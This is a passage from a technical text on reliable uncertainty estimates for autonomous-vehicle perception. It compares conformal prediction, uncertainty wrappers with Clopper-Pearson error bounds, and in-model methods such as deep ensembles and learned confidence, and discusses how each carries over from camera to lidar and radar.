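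A larger calibration set narrows the spread in coverage, but halving the spread takes about four times as many examples. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest 1,000 examples for most purposes, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

A claim of "at least 95%" coverage in a safety case needs more than an even chance of being true. The engineers can raise that chance by choosing a higher rank. With 500 frames, using the 484th score instead of the 476th gives a probability of more than 95% that the coverage is at least 95%. The average coverage rises to 96.6%, but the sets are larger and the vehicle slows more often. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) also reports that a stronger guarantee of this kind works with small samples but can give wider intervals. With large calibration sets, the difference between the two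 procedures disappears.

These calculations need independent examples, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability, and neighbouring frames from one video do not satisfy it.

### Which data have to match

Split conformal prediction assumes that, once the model is fixed, the calibration and operating examples are exchangeable. Bloomfield and colleagues, who describe the same method under the name inductive conformal prediction, instead require the calibration set to come from the same distribution as the training set.

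This mistake is easy to make because the condition is close to the right one for full conformal prediction, the original version of the method. That version retrains the model for every possible answer to every new input and uses the same examples for training and calibration, so those examples have to be exchangeable with the operating examples. In the split version, the training data can come from anywhere.

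Suppose the manufacturer trains its detector on sunny Californian roads and calibrates it on a random sample of frames from the British streets where the vehicle will drive. The guarantee holds, even though the training and calibration data differ and so fail Bloomfield and colleagues' condition. The sets may be large because the training images included no drizzle. If the manufacturer instead calibrates on held-out Californian images and then deploys the vehicle in Britain, the guarantee does not apply to the frames the vehicle records there, even though the calibration and training data match.

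The correct condition makes reuse easier in one respect, because a manufacturer that buys a detector does not need to know what data the supplier trained it on, as long as that data did not include the calibration frames. But the manufacturer does need calibration frames from the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. Frames from July provide little evidence of how reliable the confidence estimates will be in December, even if the network has not changed.

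When exchangeability fails, the method has only a weak warning of its own. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that conformal prediction can assign very high confidence to an input unlike the calibration data, and they suggest that a guard should also check a second number, called credibility. Credibility is low when even the best-fitting answer has an unusually high nonconformity score. It comes from the same ranking:

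p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

If only four of the 500 calibration scores are at least as high as the best answer's score, p is 5 ÷ 501, or about 1%, which gives the guard a reason to flag the frame. A fallen tree might trigger this check, but not if the network gave "clear road" an output of 0.99, because many ordinary frames have scores at least as high as the score that answer would get.

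### What an average can hide

Even when every assumption holds, a 95% coverage over all frames allows the misses to concentrate in the most dangerous ones. If a quarter of the frames are from the night, the miss rate could be 1% by day and 17% by night:

0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 17% = 5%

Angelopoulos and Bates give a more extreme example with two groups of people. The sets always contain the true answer for one group, which makes up 90% of the people, and never contain it for the other 10%. The overall coverage is still 90%, as guaranteed.

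In the worst case for a group, all the misses fall in it. If the group makes up a share g of the cases, its miss rate is then α ÷ g, where α is the overall miss rate. With α at 5%, the worst-case miss rate is 20% for the quarter of frames at night (5% ÷ 0.25) and 100% for any group that makes up 5% of the cases or less.

Frames with pedestrians may well be such a group. In the earlier example of bad retraining, the detector missed 40 of the 50 pedestrians in 1,000 frames and still gave the right answer 96% of the time. If it returned a one-answer set for every frame, coverage would be 96%. That is above the 95% target, so ordinary conformal prediction would not need to enlarge the sets. Recalibration alone therefore does not fix the problem that makes a stability score fail.

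The choice of nonconformity score can help even out coverage between groups. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, a score of 1 minus the output gives the smallest sets on average, but these sets tend to miss the true answer too often in hard groups and too rarely in easy ones. They describe an alternative score that ranks the answers by output and adds up the outputs from the top answer down to the true one. This often evens out coverage between easy and hard inputs, but does not guarantee it. They also recommend measuring coverage in each group on separate labelled data and reporting the lowest figure. In the day and night example, reviewers would then see 83% rather than 95%.

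### Coverage within groups

If the engineers know in advance which groups matter, they can calibrate each one separately. Suppose 375 of the 500 frames are from the day and 125 are from the night. The rank is ⌈376 × 0.95⌉ = 358 for the day frames and ⌈126 × 0.95⌉ = 120 for the night frames. Each group then has its own threshold and an average coverage of at least 95%. Coverage varies more between calibration sets for the night frames because there are fewer of them. Nine night calibration sets in ten would give a night-time coverage between about 92% and 98%.

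The groups can also depend on the true answer. The engineers do not know it for a new frame, so they test each possible answer against the calibration frames with that label. For example, they include "pedestrian" in the set if its score is no higher than the threshold for pedestrian frames. This gives at least 95% average coverage among frames that contain a pedestrian.

To cover 95% of pedestrian frames with the badly retrained detector, the threshold would have to admit most of the pedestrians that the detector now misses. If the detector's outputs for those frames look like its outputs for empty roads, "pedestrian" would enter almost every prediction set and the vehicle would slow almost everywhere. The vehicle would be too cautious to be useful, but the engineers would find out before it hit anyone. The method also fails on the cautious side when data are scarce, because "pedestrian"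 enters every prediction set if the calibration set has fewer than 19 pedestrian frames.

Both kinds of grouping are cases of Mondrian conformal prediction, which can use any division of the examples into a fixed list of groups. The main drawback is the amount of data required. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) notes that the strong guarantee within groups requires a calibration set for every group. Dividing frames by day or night, dry or wet, and the three possible answers gives 12 groups, and frames of pedestrians on wet nights will be hard to collect. Some of this collection may be unnecessary, because Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that if the scores have similar distributions in every group, a single threshold will come close to the right coverage in all of them.

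An engineer who does not know which groups matter can instead lower the permitted miss rate for everyone. An overall miss rate of 1.25% guarantees an average miss rate of at most 5% in any fixed group that makes up a quarter of the cases, since 1.25% ÷ 0.25 = 5%. The same protection for a group that makes up 1% of the cases requires an overall miss rate of 0.05%. At that level, the method needs at least 1,999 calibration frames before it can exclude any answer.

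Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that more data cannot make a useful 95% guarantee possible for each exact input, such as a particular pedestrian in a particular coat under a particular street lamp, when inputs vary continuously and nothing restricts how the answers depend on them. For every input, a method with such a guarantee would have to include each conceivable answer with a probability of at least 95%. It would do no better than a rule that ignores the image and returns all the answers 95% of the time and none otherwise.

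An exact image never occurs twice, so if the true answer changed abruptly at one particular image, no finite calibration set would reveal it. Engineers must either use averages over groups large enough to observe or assume that similar images have similar answers.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Uncertainty wrappers build the division into situations into the method itself. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, introduced them at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, with traffic sign recognition as the example. The wrapper treats the model as a black box and accounts for three sources of error:

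- Model fit is the error that remains even when the input is clear and the model is working in the conditions intended for it.
- Input quality covers anything that makes a particular input harder, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens.
- Scope compliance is the question of whether the model is being used where its developers meant it to be used.

A wrapper can use information that the model is not given. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, list a rain sensor, the angle of the sun, distance and GPS position as possible factors for a pedestrian detector. In their illustration, the detector's confidence in a bounding box is 99.99%, while the wrapper estimates the chance of error at less than 4%. The wrapper's figure looks worse, but it is based on errors that the engineers have counted.

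For input quality, the wrapper uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the factors. The questions might be whether it is dark, then whether it is raining, then whether the pedestrian is more than 20 metres away. Each path ends in a leaf, which groups inputs with a similar chance of error. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes this as dividing the model's intended scope into areas of similar uncertainty. An engineer can read the path to a leaf and see why the uncertainty estimate is high, which is harder with a neural network's score.

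A separate part of the wrapper handles scope. For traffic signs, Gerber and colleagues suggest comparing the vehicle's GPS coordinates with the boundaries of the intended area. The wrapper then combines the chance of being out of scope with the chance of error in the leaf. A cautious method counts every out-of-scope input as an error. If the chance of being out of scope is 2% and the leaf's bound is 0.69%, the total is 2% + 98% × 0.69%, or about 2.7%, most of which comes from the chance of being out of scope.

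The factors have to be available while the vehicle is driving. Distance is difficult to use with a camera-based detector, because the vehicle has no distance measurement for a pedestrian it has failed to detect. Light and rain can be measured without detecting the pedestrian.

### The bound in each leaf

The tree groups the inputs. The guarantee comes from counting errors in each leaf on labelled examples that represent the intended conditions and were not used to grow the tree. Reusing the examples that grew the tree would make the results look too good, because the algorithm chooses questions that separate errors from right answers in those examples.

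The wrapper reports an upper bound on the error rate in each leaf. A Clopper-Pearson bound is the error rate, u, at which so few errors would be just barely plausible. For x errors in n cases and a confidence of 1 − δ, it is the solution of:

Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed from i = 0 to x

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. With no errors, only the first term remains, so (1 − u)ⁿ = δ and u = 1 − δ^(1/n). For a leaf with no errors in 1,000 cases and a confidence of 99.9%, the bound is:

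u = 1 − 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.69%

If the leaf had only 100 cases and no errors, the bound would be about 6.7%. With five errors in 1,000 cases (an observed rate of 0.5%), it would be about 1.6%.

Some publications give the two-sided version, which also sets a lower limit and splits the permitted 0.1% between the two ends. The upper limit for the leaf with no errors in 1,000 cases is then about 0.76%. A safety case should state which version it uses. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses the two-sided version and explains the choice of Clopper-Pearson over the narrower Wilson interval. Clopper-Pearson bounds reach at least the stated confidence for every sample size and error rate, while Wilson intervals can fall short, especially when the error rate is close to zero, as a pedestrian detector's should be.

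The 99.9% confidence level applies to each leaf separately. In a tree with 20 leaves, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 2%. For 99.9% confidence that all 20 bounds hold, each leaf would need 99.995%, which would raise the bound for 1,000 error-free cases to about 0.99%.

Each leaf still averages over different cases. If the tree splits on darkness but not on clothing, pedestrians in dark coats and in reflective jackets share a leaf and a bound, although the detector may miss one group far more often. The estimates can therefore distinguish situations only by the factors that the engineers thought to record.

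After retraining, the error counts are out of date because they describe the previous network. The engineers may be able to keep the tree, since darkness and rain will probably still cause errors. Even if the tree's questions no longer separate easy inputs from hard ones, a fresh count on independent examples gives a valid bound for each leaf. With a poor tree, however, all the bounds end up close to the overall error rate, much as a poor nonconformity score leads to large prediction sets.

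### The pedestrian-detection study

Gerber and colleagues tested wrappers on a task similar to the vehicle example. They generated scenes with pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator, and ran a YOLOv3-based detector on the images. The simulator provides every pedestrian's position, so they could check each detection without labelling anything by hand. They collected about two million data points, which they split into training, calibration and evaluation sets of at least 400,000 each.

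One concern was that a decision tree's estimates can change abruptly. In one example, the estimated chance of error was 16% at a distance of 11.450 and 43% at 11.451, with the other factors unchanged. Nothing about the scene justifies such a jump. A guard with a 30% threshold would switch from normal driving to braking because of this tiny change in distance, and might switch back in the next frame.

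They compared the ordinary tree with five softer alternatives, including random forests, which average many trees, and fuzzy trees, in which an input can belong partly to several leaves. In their simplified example of a fuzzy tree, an input belongs half to a leaf with an estimate of 0.38 and a quarter each to leaves with estimates of 0.08 and 0.24. The combined estimate is:

0.5 × 0.38 + 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.27

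The fuzzy trees removed the jumps, but the ordinary tree gave the best uncertainty estimates overall and was among the easiest to interpret and the fastest to run. Random forests gave the second-best estimates but only partly smoothed the jumps. Gerber and colleagues concluded that the choice depends on the application and did not recommend one approach for general use.

The ordinary tree is also easier to defend in a safety case, because its bound is based on a count of errors in one leaf, which a reviewer can check. A weighted mixture of several leaves has no such count, so its bound would need a separate justification. The jumps may be easier to handle in the guard, for example by requiring the estimate to stay low for several frames before the vehicle speeds up again.

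The study is good evidence that engineers can build a wrapper for a pedestrian detector and calibrate it on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about how the wrapper would perform on real roads, because simulated rain differs from real rain and error counts from a simulator give a bound only for that simulator. As with conformal prediction, the manufacturer would have to count errors again on frames from the streets where the vehicle drives, and those frames don't come with labels as simulated ones do.

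### Comparing the two guarantees

Conformal prediction and wrappers make different promises, so a safety case cannot swap one for the other without changing the claim.

| | Split conformal prediction | Uncertainty wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A set of possible answers | One answer with a bound on its chance of error |
| Who chooses the error rate | The engineers, in advance | Nobody: it depends on the errors in the leaf |
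| Effect of a poor model | Larger sets | Higher bounds |
| Usual guarantee | On average over calibration sets | With a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, for the calibration set in use |
| Cases covered by the guarantee | All cases together, or fixed groups | All cases in one leaf |
| Fitted again for a new model | The threshold | The error count in every leaf |

The two methods' usual guarantees differ less than they seem to. The stricter conformal threshold, at rank 484 of 500, comes from the same binomial calculation as a Clopper-Pearson bound. The 16 calibration examples above the threshold count as misses, and 16 misses in 500 are few enough to support a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. An engineer can therefore use either method to make a claim about the particular calibration set in use.

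*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares conformal prediction, an uncertainty wrapper and a method that estimates uncertainty inside the model. The wrapper gave the most reliable estimates of the chance that a single answer was wrong. Jöckel and colleagues acknowledge that conformal prediction was not designed for that task, so this result mainly confirms that each method should be used for its intended purpose.

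Their more useful finding is that, for prediction sets, combining conformal prediction with a wrapper did better than the other approaches at giving larger sets to harder inputs and keeping coverage consistent across situations. This fits the theory, since ordinary conformal prediction guarantees only average coverage and a wrapper supplies information about the situation. Kläs helped invent the wrapper, and all four authors worked at the institute that developed it, so a comparison by an independent group would be stronger evidence.

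For the pedestrian detector, the choice between a set and a bound depends on what the guard can do with each. A set containing "pedestrian" and "cyclist" is useful to a vehicle that should brake for both, while a bound of 0.69% is easier to use in calculating overall risk. In either case, the manufacturer needs a fresh labelled sample from the vehicle's operating conditions for each new network, with enough pedestrians at night to support a separate figure for them.

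## The case for reading confidence from inside the model

A network may calculate thousands of values for an image before it reduces them to three scores, for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "clear road". Supporters of internal confidence methods argue that this reduction removes signs of error that a black-box method can't recover. Gerber and colleagues call an estimate "in-model" if the model supplies it and "outside-model" if an independent component does. Deep ensembles and learned confidence are two in-model methods for neural networks. Both require control over training, so a manufacturer that buys a finished detector can't add them.

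### Information that the output leaves out

Softmax, the usual last step of a classifier, converts raw outputs into scores that add up to 1 and depend only on the gaps between the raw outputs. Suppose one frame has raw outputs of 10 for "pedestrian" and 8 for "clear road", and another has 3 and 1. Both get a score of 0.88 for "pedestrian". If familiar images usually produce raw outputs near 10, a check on the raw outputs could flag the second frame as unusual.

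The score can even rise as an image becomes less familiar. *Know Your Limits* (2021) explains why this can happen in ReLU networks, a common type that is piecewise linear. Far from the training data, the gap between two raw outputs can keep growing linearly, and softmax turns a large gap into a score near 1. A gap of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995.

Object detectors also discard information when they filter boxes, usually proposing many candidates and dropping those with low scores. *Gradient Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2023) warns that underconfidence can cause a detector to overlook pedestrians and cyclists. A pedestrian in a dark coat might have a candidate box with a score of 0.2, which a cut-off of 0.3 would remove. A guard that reads only the final boxes would have no score for that pedestrian, but an internal method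 could still examine the discarded box.

In principle, the best confidence score based on a network's internal values is at least as good as the best score based on its output for the same image, because the output can be calculated from those values. In practice, engineers have to fit the score on limited data, and thousands of internal values contain many accidental patterns that the score could fit by mistake. The argument also doesn't apply to a wrapper with a rain sensor, which has information that the network never received.

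### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). Developers train several networks separately for the same task and run them all on each input. *JUCAL* (2026), which deals with the calibration of ensembles, gives the classical rule for combining M networks as a plain average of their probabilities:

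p̄(y | x) = (1/M) × Σ pₘ(y | x)

Here pₘ(y | x) is the probability that network m gives to answer y for input x.

The individual outputs contain more information than the average. Five networks give "pedestrian" an average probability of 0.6 if each gives it 0.6, or if three give it 1 and two give it 0. In the first case, all five outputs indicate that the image is ambiguous. In the second, the networks have learned different rules, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer for such images and that more of them might help. A guard that reads all five outputs can distinguish the two cases.

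Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one. *You can have your ensemble and run it too* (2023) describes this as typically too much for a vehicle, which has limited hardware and must respond quickly. It proposes running one network per frame, in rotation, and combining the predictions over several frames. This takes no more computing than a single network, although the vehicle still has to store all of them. The paper reports that, on sequences of traffic signs, the method kept the benefits of a full ensemble and recognised unfamiliar inputs better than single models did. However, a traffic sign stays in view for many frames. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the vehicle may have to react after only one network has processed the scene.

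### Learned confidence

A network with learned confidence has an extra output, c, between 0 and 1. During training, the developers use c to mix the correct answer, y, into the network's prediction, p:

p′ = cp + (1 − c)y

They then calculate the training loss, which measures error, from the adjusted prediction p′. Suppose an image contains a pedestrian but the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of only 0.2. If c is 0.5, the adjusted value rises to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. A low c therefore reduces the loss from a wrong answer.

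Without a further term, training would push c to 0 everywhere, because the adjusted prediction would then always equal the correct answer. The developers therefore add a penalty for low confidence, L_c, with a weight k:

L = L_t(p′, y) + k × L_c(c)

L_t is the loss for the adjusted prediction. Training now favours a low c only where the network is likely to be wrong.

A simplified calculation shows why c is not the probability of being right. Take a group of similar frames on which the network always gives its chosen answer an output of 1, and is wrong in a share e of them. With the common logarithmic forms of both losses, right answers have no prediction loss and wrong ones have a loss of −ln(1 − c). The average total loss is:

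−e × ln(1 − c) − k × ln(c)

This is lowest when c = k ÷ (k + e). If the network is wrong on 10% of the frames, c is 0.5 when k is 0.1, 0.8 when k is 0.4, and 0.9 when k is 0.9. Only the last value matches the network's 90% accuracy.

By the same formula, a threshold of 0.8 accepts groups of frames with error rates up to 2.5% when k is 0.1, and up to 10% when k is 0.4. The score c remains useful because it still ranks the groups correctly in both cases, but the engineers have to find a new threshold when k changes.

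This can happen even if nobody changes a setting. In the version Bloomfield and colleagues describe, developers set a budget for the confidence penalty, and training raises or lowers k to stay near it. Retraining on new images can therefore end with a different k. Bloomfield and colleagues also question the budget because it requires a fixed amount of uncertainty whatever the data, when every c should be low on random noise and high on very clearly separated classes.

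In the experiments that Bloomfield and colleagues cite, the best threshold for catching wrong answers was very similar to the best one for catching unfamiliar inputs. Engineers might therefore be able to reset the threshold without a large collection of unfamiliar images, although they would still need labelled examples of the new network's errors.

### Measured gains from access

The best evidence for in-model methods comes from Henne and colleagues, who tested them on small photographs and German traffic signs. Bloomfield and colleagues note that learned confidence and deep ensembles gave the best trade-off between remaining error and remaining accuracy on both datasets in those tests. Jaeger and colleagues ran a wider comparison and found that plain softmax confidence did best overall, which gives less reason to expect a gain. The Henne and Jaeger studies both tested image classifiers.

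A project funded by netidee, an Austrian grant programme, found little benefit from three in-model methods for object detectors. In *Evalutation of multiple uncertainty model on multiple datasets*, the project compared them with the simplest score, 1 minus the detector's own class confidence. The methods were an ensemble; Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with random units switched off; and evidential learning, which trains a network to output its uncertainty. None of them separated right boxes from wrong ones better than the simplest score did, and the ensemble had the largest fall in detection quality.

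A follow-up, netidee's *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods for object detection*, measured speed on a powerful data-centre chip. The plain detector processed about 750 frames per second and the ensemble fewer than 600. These are project posts, not peer-reviewed papers. Also, a test of how well a score sorts boxes does not measure whether internal signals could reveal a pedestrian the detector did not box. For language models, the study of code generation mentioned earlier found that internal signals were more informative, so the value of access to a model's internals may depend on the task.

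*Could We Relieve AI/ML Models of the Responsibility of Providing Dependable Uncertainty Estimates?* (Jöckel and Kläs, 2021) compared deep ensembles with an uncertainty wrapper. Gerber and colleagues report that wrappers were especially beneficial in the difficult conditions it tested, such as limited training data. They say wrappers give statistically sound estimates that are easier to interpret, whereas ensembles generally come without statistical guarantees. Jöckel and Kläs also co-wrote this summary, so it is not independent.

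The usual measure for such comparisons is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened (1 for an error and 0 for a right answer). Lower is better. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) splits it into three parts:

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

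Variance depends only on the model's overall error rate. Resolution measures how well the estimates distinguish easy cases from hard ones. Unreliability is the mismatch between estimated and observed error rates. Overconfidence is the part of that mismatch that comes from error estimates that are too low.

A score can do well on this measure and still be unsafe. In a hypothetical test, a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 frames, and an internal score and a wrapper each divide the frames into two groups:

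| | Internal score | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in each group | 900 and 100 | 500 and 500 |
| Estimated error rate | 0% and 82% | 5% and 18% |
| Observed error rate | 2% and 82% | 4% and 16% |
| Brier score | 0.033 | 0.087 |

The internal score has the better Brier score because it is much better at finding the hard frames. But it also assigns 0% risk to 900 frames that contain 18 errors, and this overconfidence adds less than 0.0004 to its Brier score. The wrapper is worse at separating hard frames from easy ones, but neither of its estimates is too low. A safety case that needs an upper bound on the error rate could use the wrapper's estimates but not the internal score's 0%.

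### Failures shared with the model

The main objection to in-model confidence is that the model and its confidence score can fail together. Bloomfield and colleagues think that confidence calculated as part of the prediction is unlikely to be diverse enough to serve as a monitor on its own. Learned confidence uses the same image, the same training labels and most of the same weights as the answer it checks. If the people labelling the training images overlooked pedestrians in dark coats, the network would learn to answer "clear road" for those images. Its answer would match the wrong label, so training would also favour a high confidence score.

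An ensemble has the same problem if all its members learn from the same labels. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that a majority vote of five independent sensors, each right 90% of the time, would be right 99.1% of the time, and they compare this with the gain from an ensemble. The calculation requires independent errors. If half of each network's errors came from a cause that affects all five, such as mislabelled dark coats, the majority would be wrong in about 5.1% of cases instead of 0.9%.

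Black-box methods do not automatically avoid this problem, because moving the calculation outside the model makes little difference if it still depends on the model's mistaken answers. Attribution-based confidence, for example, can be high when the network has learned to ignore a pedestrian.

A monitor that looks at the data instead can miss a model's errors on inputs that resemble its training data. *SafeML*, which works with many types of model, compares the inputs a model receives in use with its training data, class by class, and estimates accuracy from the difference. In one test on artificial data, a simple linear classifier was right 59% of the time on average, but five versions of the monitor estimated its accuracy at between 76% and 99%. The monitor also has to collect a buffer of inputs before it can compare them reliably, so it would be too slow to flag a single surprising frame.

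Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving the guard a different type of input data or running it on a different computer. For the pedestrian detector, a separate light sensor could warn of darkness even when the network is confident. A second computer would protect against a hardware fault but not bad labels. As a third option, they suggest accepting some dependence between model and guard, justifying how much there is, and allowing for it in the assurance confidence.

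### Using an internal score in a wrapper

Engineers can also use the internal score as a factor in a wrapper's decision tree. Wrappers already allow learned measures. Gerber and colleagues, for example, mention detecting rain with a neural network instead of a rain sensor. A tree that checks whether it is dark could then check whether c is above 0.8.

Suppose the leaf for dark frames has 20 errors in 1,000 calibration frames. Its upper bound on the error rate, at 99.9% confidence, is about 3.8%. Now suppose c is above 0.8 in 800 of these frames, which contain 2 of the errors. Splitting the leaf at 0.8 gives a bound of about 1.4% for these frames and about 17% for the other 200. The vehicle could then drive normally in the first group and slow down in the second, whereas the original leaf gives all 1,000 frames the same bound.

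The bounds come from counted errors, so c does not have to be a probability. Counting errors also gives some protection against shared failures. If the network is confidently wrong about pedestrians in dark coats, those errors fall in the leaf with high c and raise its bound, provided that the calibration sample includes correctly labelled examples of such pedestrians.

After retraining, c has a new scale, so 0.8 may be a poor threshold for dividing the frames. The engineers could choose a better one on separate labelled data before they count the errors again. However, the wrapper would depend on a model that supplies c, which an outside supplier or a hosted service may not expose. For such a model, the engineers would have to remove the question about c from the tree and recount the errors.

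## What carries over from one type of sensor to another

When the manufacturer swaps the camera for a lidar sensor, the new network receives a list of points in space instead of a grid of pixels. Bloomfield and colleagues expect attribution-based confidence to work "with a wide variety of sensors". The steps of the method carry over, but the alterations central to it depend on the sensor. The engineers can also keep part of every other method, but must replace the rest.

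| Method | What stays | What engineers must redefine or collect again |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based confidence | Altering the input, rerunning the model and counting unchanged answers | The alteration, the baseline, the meaning of "same answer" and the threshold |
| Conformal prediction | Ranking the calibration scores, and the coverage proof | The nonconformity score, labels and calibration set |
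| Uncertainty wrapper | The tree-building procedure, the error count and the formula for the bound | The quality factors, scope check, labels and calibration set |
| Deep ensembles and learned confidence | The training recipe | The networks and the threshold |

The software interface can also stay the same. A guard that slows the vehicle when an error bound exceeds 2% works the same way for camera, lidar and radar. The risk is that the software will still run if nobody has replaced the parts in the right-hand column.

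### Black pixels, missing points and radar returns

A camera records a value for every pixel, and that value can be black. A black patch on a pedestrian's coat may look odd, but a shadow or a dark bag could produce something similar.

Lidar has no equivalent of a black pixel. A lidar point usually consists of three coordinates and the strength of the reflection, so setting them all to zero, as Jha and colleagues do with pixels, puts the point inside the sensor. Integrated gradients would also scale the whole scene down towards that baseline. At the halfway point, every pedestrian would be half as tall and half as far away, and the network's gradients for such a scene may be a poor guide to its behaviour on a real one.

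Deleting points is more realistic, since a dark or wet surface may reflect too little light for the sensor to register. But deleting an object's points doesn't accurately simulate its absence. If a pedestrian's arm were not there, the laser pulses would hit the wall behind it. Unless points are added on the wall, the scan looks as if something absorbed the light. Moving points sideways can also be unrealistic, because it can put them where the sensor never fired a pulse. An error in measured distance moves a point along its beam.

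*OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) deletes lidar points to find which ones a detector relies on. The method uses only the detector's inputs and outputs, partly because some lidar detectors process the points in a way that blocks gradients. It divides space into small cubes and deletes all the points in randomly chosen cubes, which resembles one object partly hiding another. It shifts and rotates the cubes each time so that the same points do not always disappear together.

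The number of points to delete depends on distance, because the number of points on a surface falls with the square of its distance from the sensor. A pedestrian with 200 points at 10 metres would have about 12 at 40 metres. Deleting 10 points removes 5% of the near pedestrian and 80% of the far one, so a stability score based on a fixed number of deletions would mostly measure distance. Schinagl and colleagues therefore delete more cubes near the sensor than far from it. They also compare boxes by class, confidence, position, rotation and size, which helps define when a detector has given the same answer. An engineer could combine these two methods into a stability score, but would still have to test whether stable detections are more often correct.

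Radar needs different rules again. It sends out radio waves and reports a return where the reflected energy is strong enough, often with the object's speed towards or away from the sensor. A pedestrian may produce only a few returns, so removing one can remove much of the evidence. Radio waves can bounce off a wall and create a false return, so realistic alterations should include adding returns. Some combinations could hardly occur, such as two returns from the same parked van with very different speeds, and a network's answer to such an input is weak evidence of how it will behave on the road.

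### Prediction sets for detectors

In conformal prediction, the nonconformity score has to suit the model's output. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) put an interval around each of the four coordinates of a bounding box in a camera image. To get 95% coverage of the whole box, they divide the permitted 5% miss rate equally, allowing 1.25% for each coordinate. This works regardless of how the errors are related, because the chance of missing at least one coordinate cannot exceed the sum of the chances of missing each one.

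A lidar box usually has seven numbers: three for position, three for size and one for heading. Each would get a miss rate of about 0.71%, which would raise the minimum calibration set from 79 boxes to 139 and widen each interval. The score for heading would also have to treat 359° and 1° as two degrees apart.

Intervals can be made wider for boxes that are harder to predict. Ries and colleagues scaled the intervals by the network's own estimate of its variance. On three driving datasets, this improved overlap by up to 19% without reducing coverage, but it requires a network trained to estimate variance. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) instead used features of the box, such as its size, shape, confidence and distance from the edge of the image. At 90% coverage, this shrank the intervals from 102 pixels to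 51 and added about 3.5 milliseconds of computing per frame. Distance from the edge is useful because objects there are often only partly in view. A lidar that scans a full circle has no left or right edge, so engineers would need another feature.

An interval around a detected box doesn't account for a pedestrian the detector missed. To account for missed objects, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, calibrated the detector's confidence threshold. They kept one camera detector unchanged and allowed it to miss at most 20% of the labelled objects in an image on average. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept misses between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

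Night was harder. On another dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Recalibrating for night brought misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a vehicle to slow down for each one. Taylor and colleagues changed only the conditions, so an engineer has even less reason to trust an old threshold when the sensor changes as well.

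Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, came closer to testing a sensor change. They ran ensembles of four lidar networks on two collections of driving recordings, nuScenes and KITTI, and used the disagreement between the four boxes as a score. They then took a threshold selected on nuScenes and applied it to KITTI without adjustment:

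| | nuScenes | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for separating right from wrong boxes | 0.749 | 0.905 |
| Median disagreement for right boxes | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Wrong boxes that the threshold accepted | 8% | about 25% |

The score ranked boxes better on KITTI, but disagreement was lower there overall, so the old threshold let through three times the share of wrong boxes. A method can therefore work well on new data even when its old threshold fails. Because the sensor, the location and the trained networks all changed together, we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the shift came from the sensor.

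### Quality factors for other instruments

Darkness is an obvious factor for a camera's wrapper. It matters much less for lidar, which supplies its own light, while spray from other vehicles may matter more. For radar, the engineers might record nearby metal barriers or interference from other radars. If they reused the camera's decision tree for lidar, splitting frames by darkness might produce two groups with almost the same error rate.

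*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* applied wrappers to flow cytometry, which differs much more from a camera. Flow cytometry passes blood cells one at a time through laser light and identifies them from the light they scatter and emit. The study used samples from 100 healthy donors and put wrappers around small neural networks, each of which recognised one of four cell types. Factors such as rain and darkness did not apply, so the researchers used the strength of the light signals and developed new factors, including how densely a cell's neighbours clustered around it in the same blood sample and how many cells in its cluster received the same label.

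The new factors helped only in some cases. For natural killer cells, combining density and cluster agreement reduced the Brier score from 0.0051 to 0.0043. For B cells and T cells, which the networks already recognised very accurately, the new factors did not improve the estimates. A factor based on a cell's percentile rank made the estimates for natural killer cells worse, with a Brier score of 0.0059. Each new instrument therefore needs people who understand it to propose factors, and those factors need to be tested. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes another transfer, to an existing component at the automotive engineering company IAV, but gives no performance figures.

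### Frames from the same drive

At ten frames per second, a pedestrian in view for three seconds appears in 30 frames. If the detector misses her in one frame because of her dark coat, it will probably miss her in the next. These frames are not exchangeable with frames from other drives, because shuffling them together would destroy the resemblance between neighbouring frames. Even if coverage over many drives is 95%, the misses may come in long runs involving the same pedestrian.

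Repeated frames also contain less information than their number suggests. A standard approximation for n frames in groups of m, with correlation r between the errors in a group, is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

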